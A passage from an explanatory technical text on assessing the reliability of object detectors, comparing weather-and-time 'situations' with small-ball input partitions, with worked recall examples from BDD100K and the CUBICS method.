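| 50% | 0.65 | 0.001 |

If 1% of the clear-daylight evidence is misread as foggy dawn, it adds 42 people to that condition, almost twice as many as the 22 who belong there. At 3%, foggy dawn looks slightly safer than a rainy night. The uncertainty also falls, because every added observation increases the denominator even when it belongs elsewhere. Misreading conditions therefore produces wrong estimates with too little uncertainty for the rare situations that the method is supposed to expose.

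Fractional updates do not solve this problem. Suppose fog and clear weather are equally common, with true recalls of 0.25 and 0.65. For every image, the weather classifier assigns a probability of 0.8 to one condition, and that condition is correct 80% of the time. The evidence credited to fog is then 68% foggy and 32% clear observations, and the reverse holds for clear weather. Even with unlimited data, the recall estimates settle at 0.38 for fog and 0.52 for clear weather.

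In 2018, Yu and colleagues trained a network to recognise weather and scene in BDD100K, and it was right about 50 to 60% of the time. Newer networks should do better, but detecting a rare condition requires a very low rate of false alarms. A visibility sensor or weather-station records could help.

### Named situations and small balls compared

| | Small cells or balls | Named situations |
|---|---|---|
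| Labels | One per ball, extended to everything in it; a vote by the classifier in empty cells | One per object, plus weather and time for each image |
| Number of parts | 62,500 cells on the Siemens square; 25,000 to 70,000 balls for images | About 15 on BDD100K |
| Evidence in each part | Many artificial variations of one image | Many real objects |
| Small disturbances | Measured, for the assumed kind of noise | Not measured |
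| Uniformity within a part | Same label and equally likely inputs assumed | Constant failure rate assumed |
| Readability | A ball has no everyday meaning | An assessor can name and restrict a situation |

The number of situations stays small only if the list of conditions is short. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations, nearly as many as the cells on the Siemens square, and most would contain no data. Giving each situation its own strict bound would also require many more trials. A bound of one in a thousand requires 3,000 error-free trials, so 15 situations would require 45,000, and engineers would have to seek out conditions such as fog to complete them.

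Herd and colleagues suggest a hierarchy of situations as a remedy. Work from 2025 and 2026 applies the same kind of partition to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* presents HIP-LLM, a method that splits tasks into domains such as coding and then into subdomains. It weights the success counts by expected use and, for subdomains with little data, also uses evidence from related ones.

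A constant failure rate is a strong assumption for a part as broad as clear daylight, which includes people close to the car and people hundreds of metres away. Missing the near ones is far more dangerous. In the BDD100K training images that Becker and colleagues resized for their detector, 63% of people on city streets by day were under 32 pixels tall, compared with 45% in residential areas at night. If a detector found half of the small people and 85% of the larger ones whatever the light, its recall would be 0.63 on the city streets by day and 0.69 in the residential areas at night, and an assessor might wrongly conclude that darkness improves detection.

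The obvious conditions may also be the wrong ones to divide operation by. Becker and colleagues measured how far a fixed detector's hits and false alarms on vehicles changed between conditions, across all confidence thresholds. On their scale, two samples from the same weather condition differed by up to 0.44. Rain, snow and cloud by day differed from clear daylight by only 0.41 to 0.50, while clear, rainy and snowy nights differed from it by 1.77 to 2.36. Daytime highways differed from city streets by 1.14, yet the CUBICS test did not separate kinds of road. These results are for vehicles and a smaller detector, YOLOv10-Nano, so they do not establish which conditions matter for detecting people. They show that an assessor can measure how much conditions affect a detector before choosing the situations.

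Conditions can also change within a situation after testing. CUBICS gives old and new evidence equal weight, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge. If a scratched lens lowered recall in clear daylight to 0.45, the estimate would still be 0.61 after another 1,000 people.

The clearest advantage of named situations is that they are easy to understand. An operator can ban driving in fog, or send a team to record more of it. Herd and colleagues recommend more work on the detector where recall is low and well established, and more testing where recall looks adequate but uncertain. They put foggy dawn in the second group, although its recall of 0.25 is not adequate. Restricting use at foggy dawn and collecting more data are still sensible responses.

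Each partition misses weaknesses that the other can reveal. A detector could find every person in the recorded images and lose half of them after a slight increase in sensor noise, and its CUBICS figures would be perfect until such noise appeared in the data. Testing within small balls would reveal that weakness but show little about the effects of weather. If fog blends a dark coat of brightness 0.2 halfway into a grey background of 0.8, the coat's brightness rises by 0.3 to 0.5. That change is three times the radius Dong and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, so the ball around the clear image does not contain the foggy one.

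An assessor could combine the two by drawing labelled images from one situation at a time and adding measured sensor noise to each image. This would give one error rate for noisy images in clear daylight and another for noisy images on rainy nights. The assessor would still have almost no images of foggy dawns to start from.
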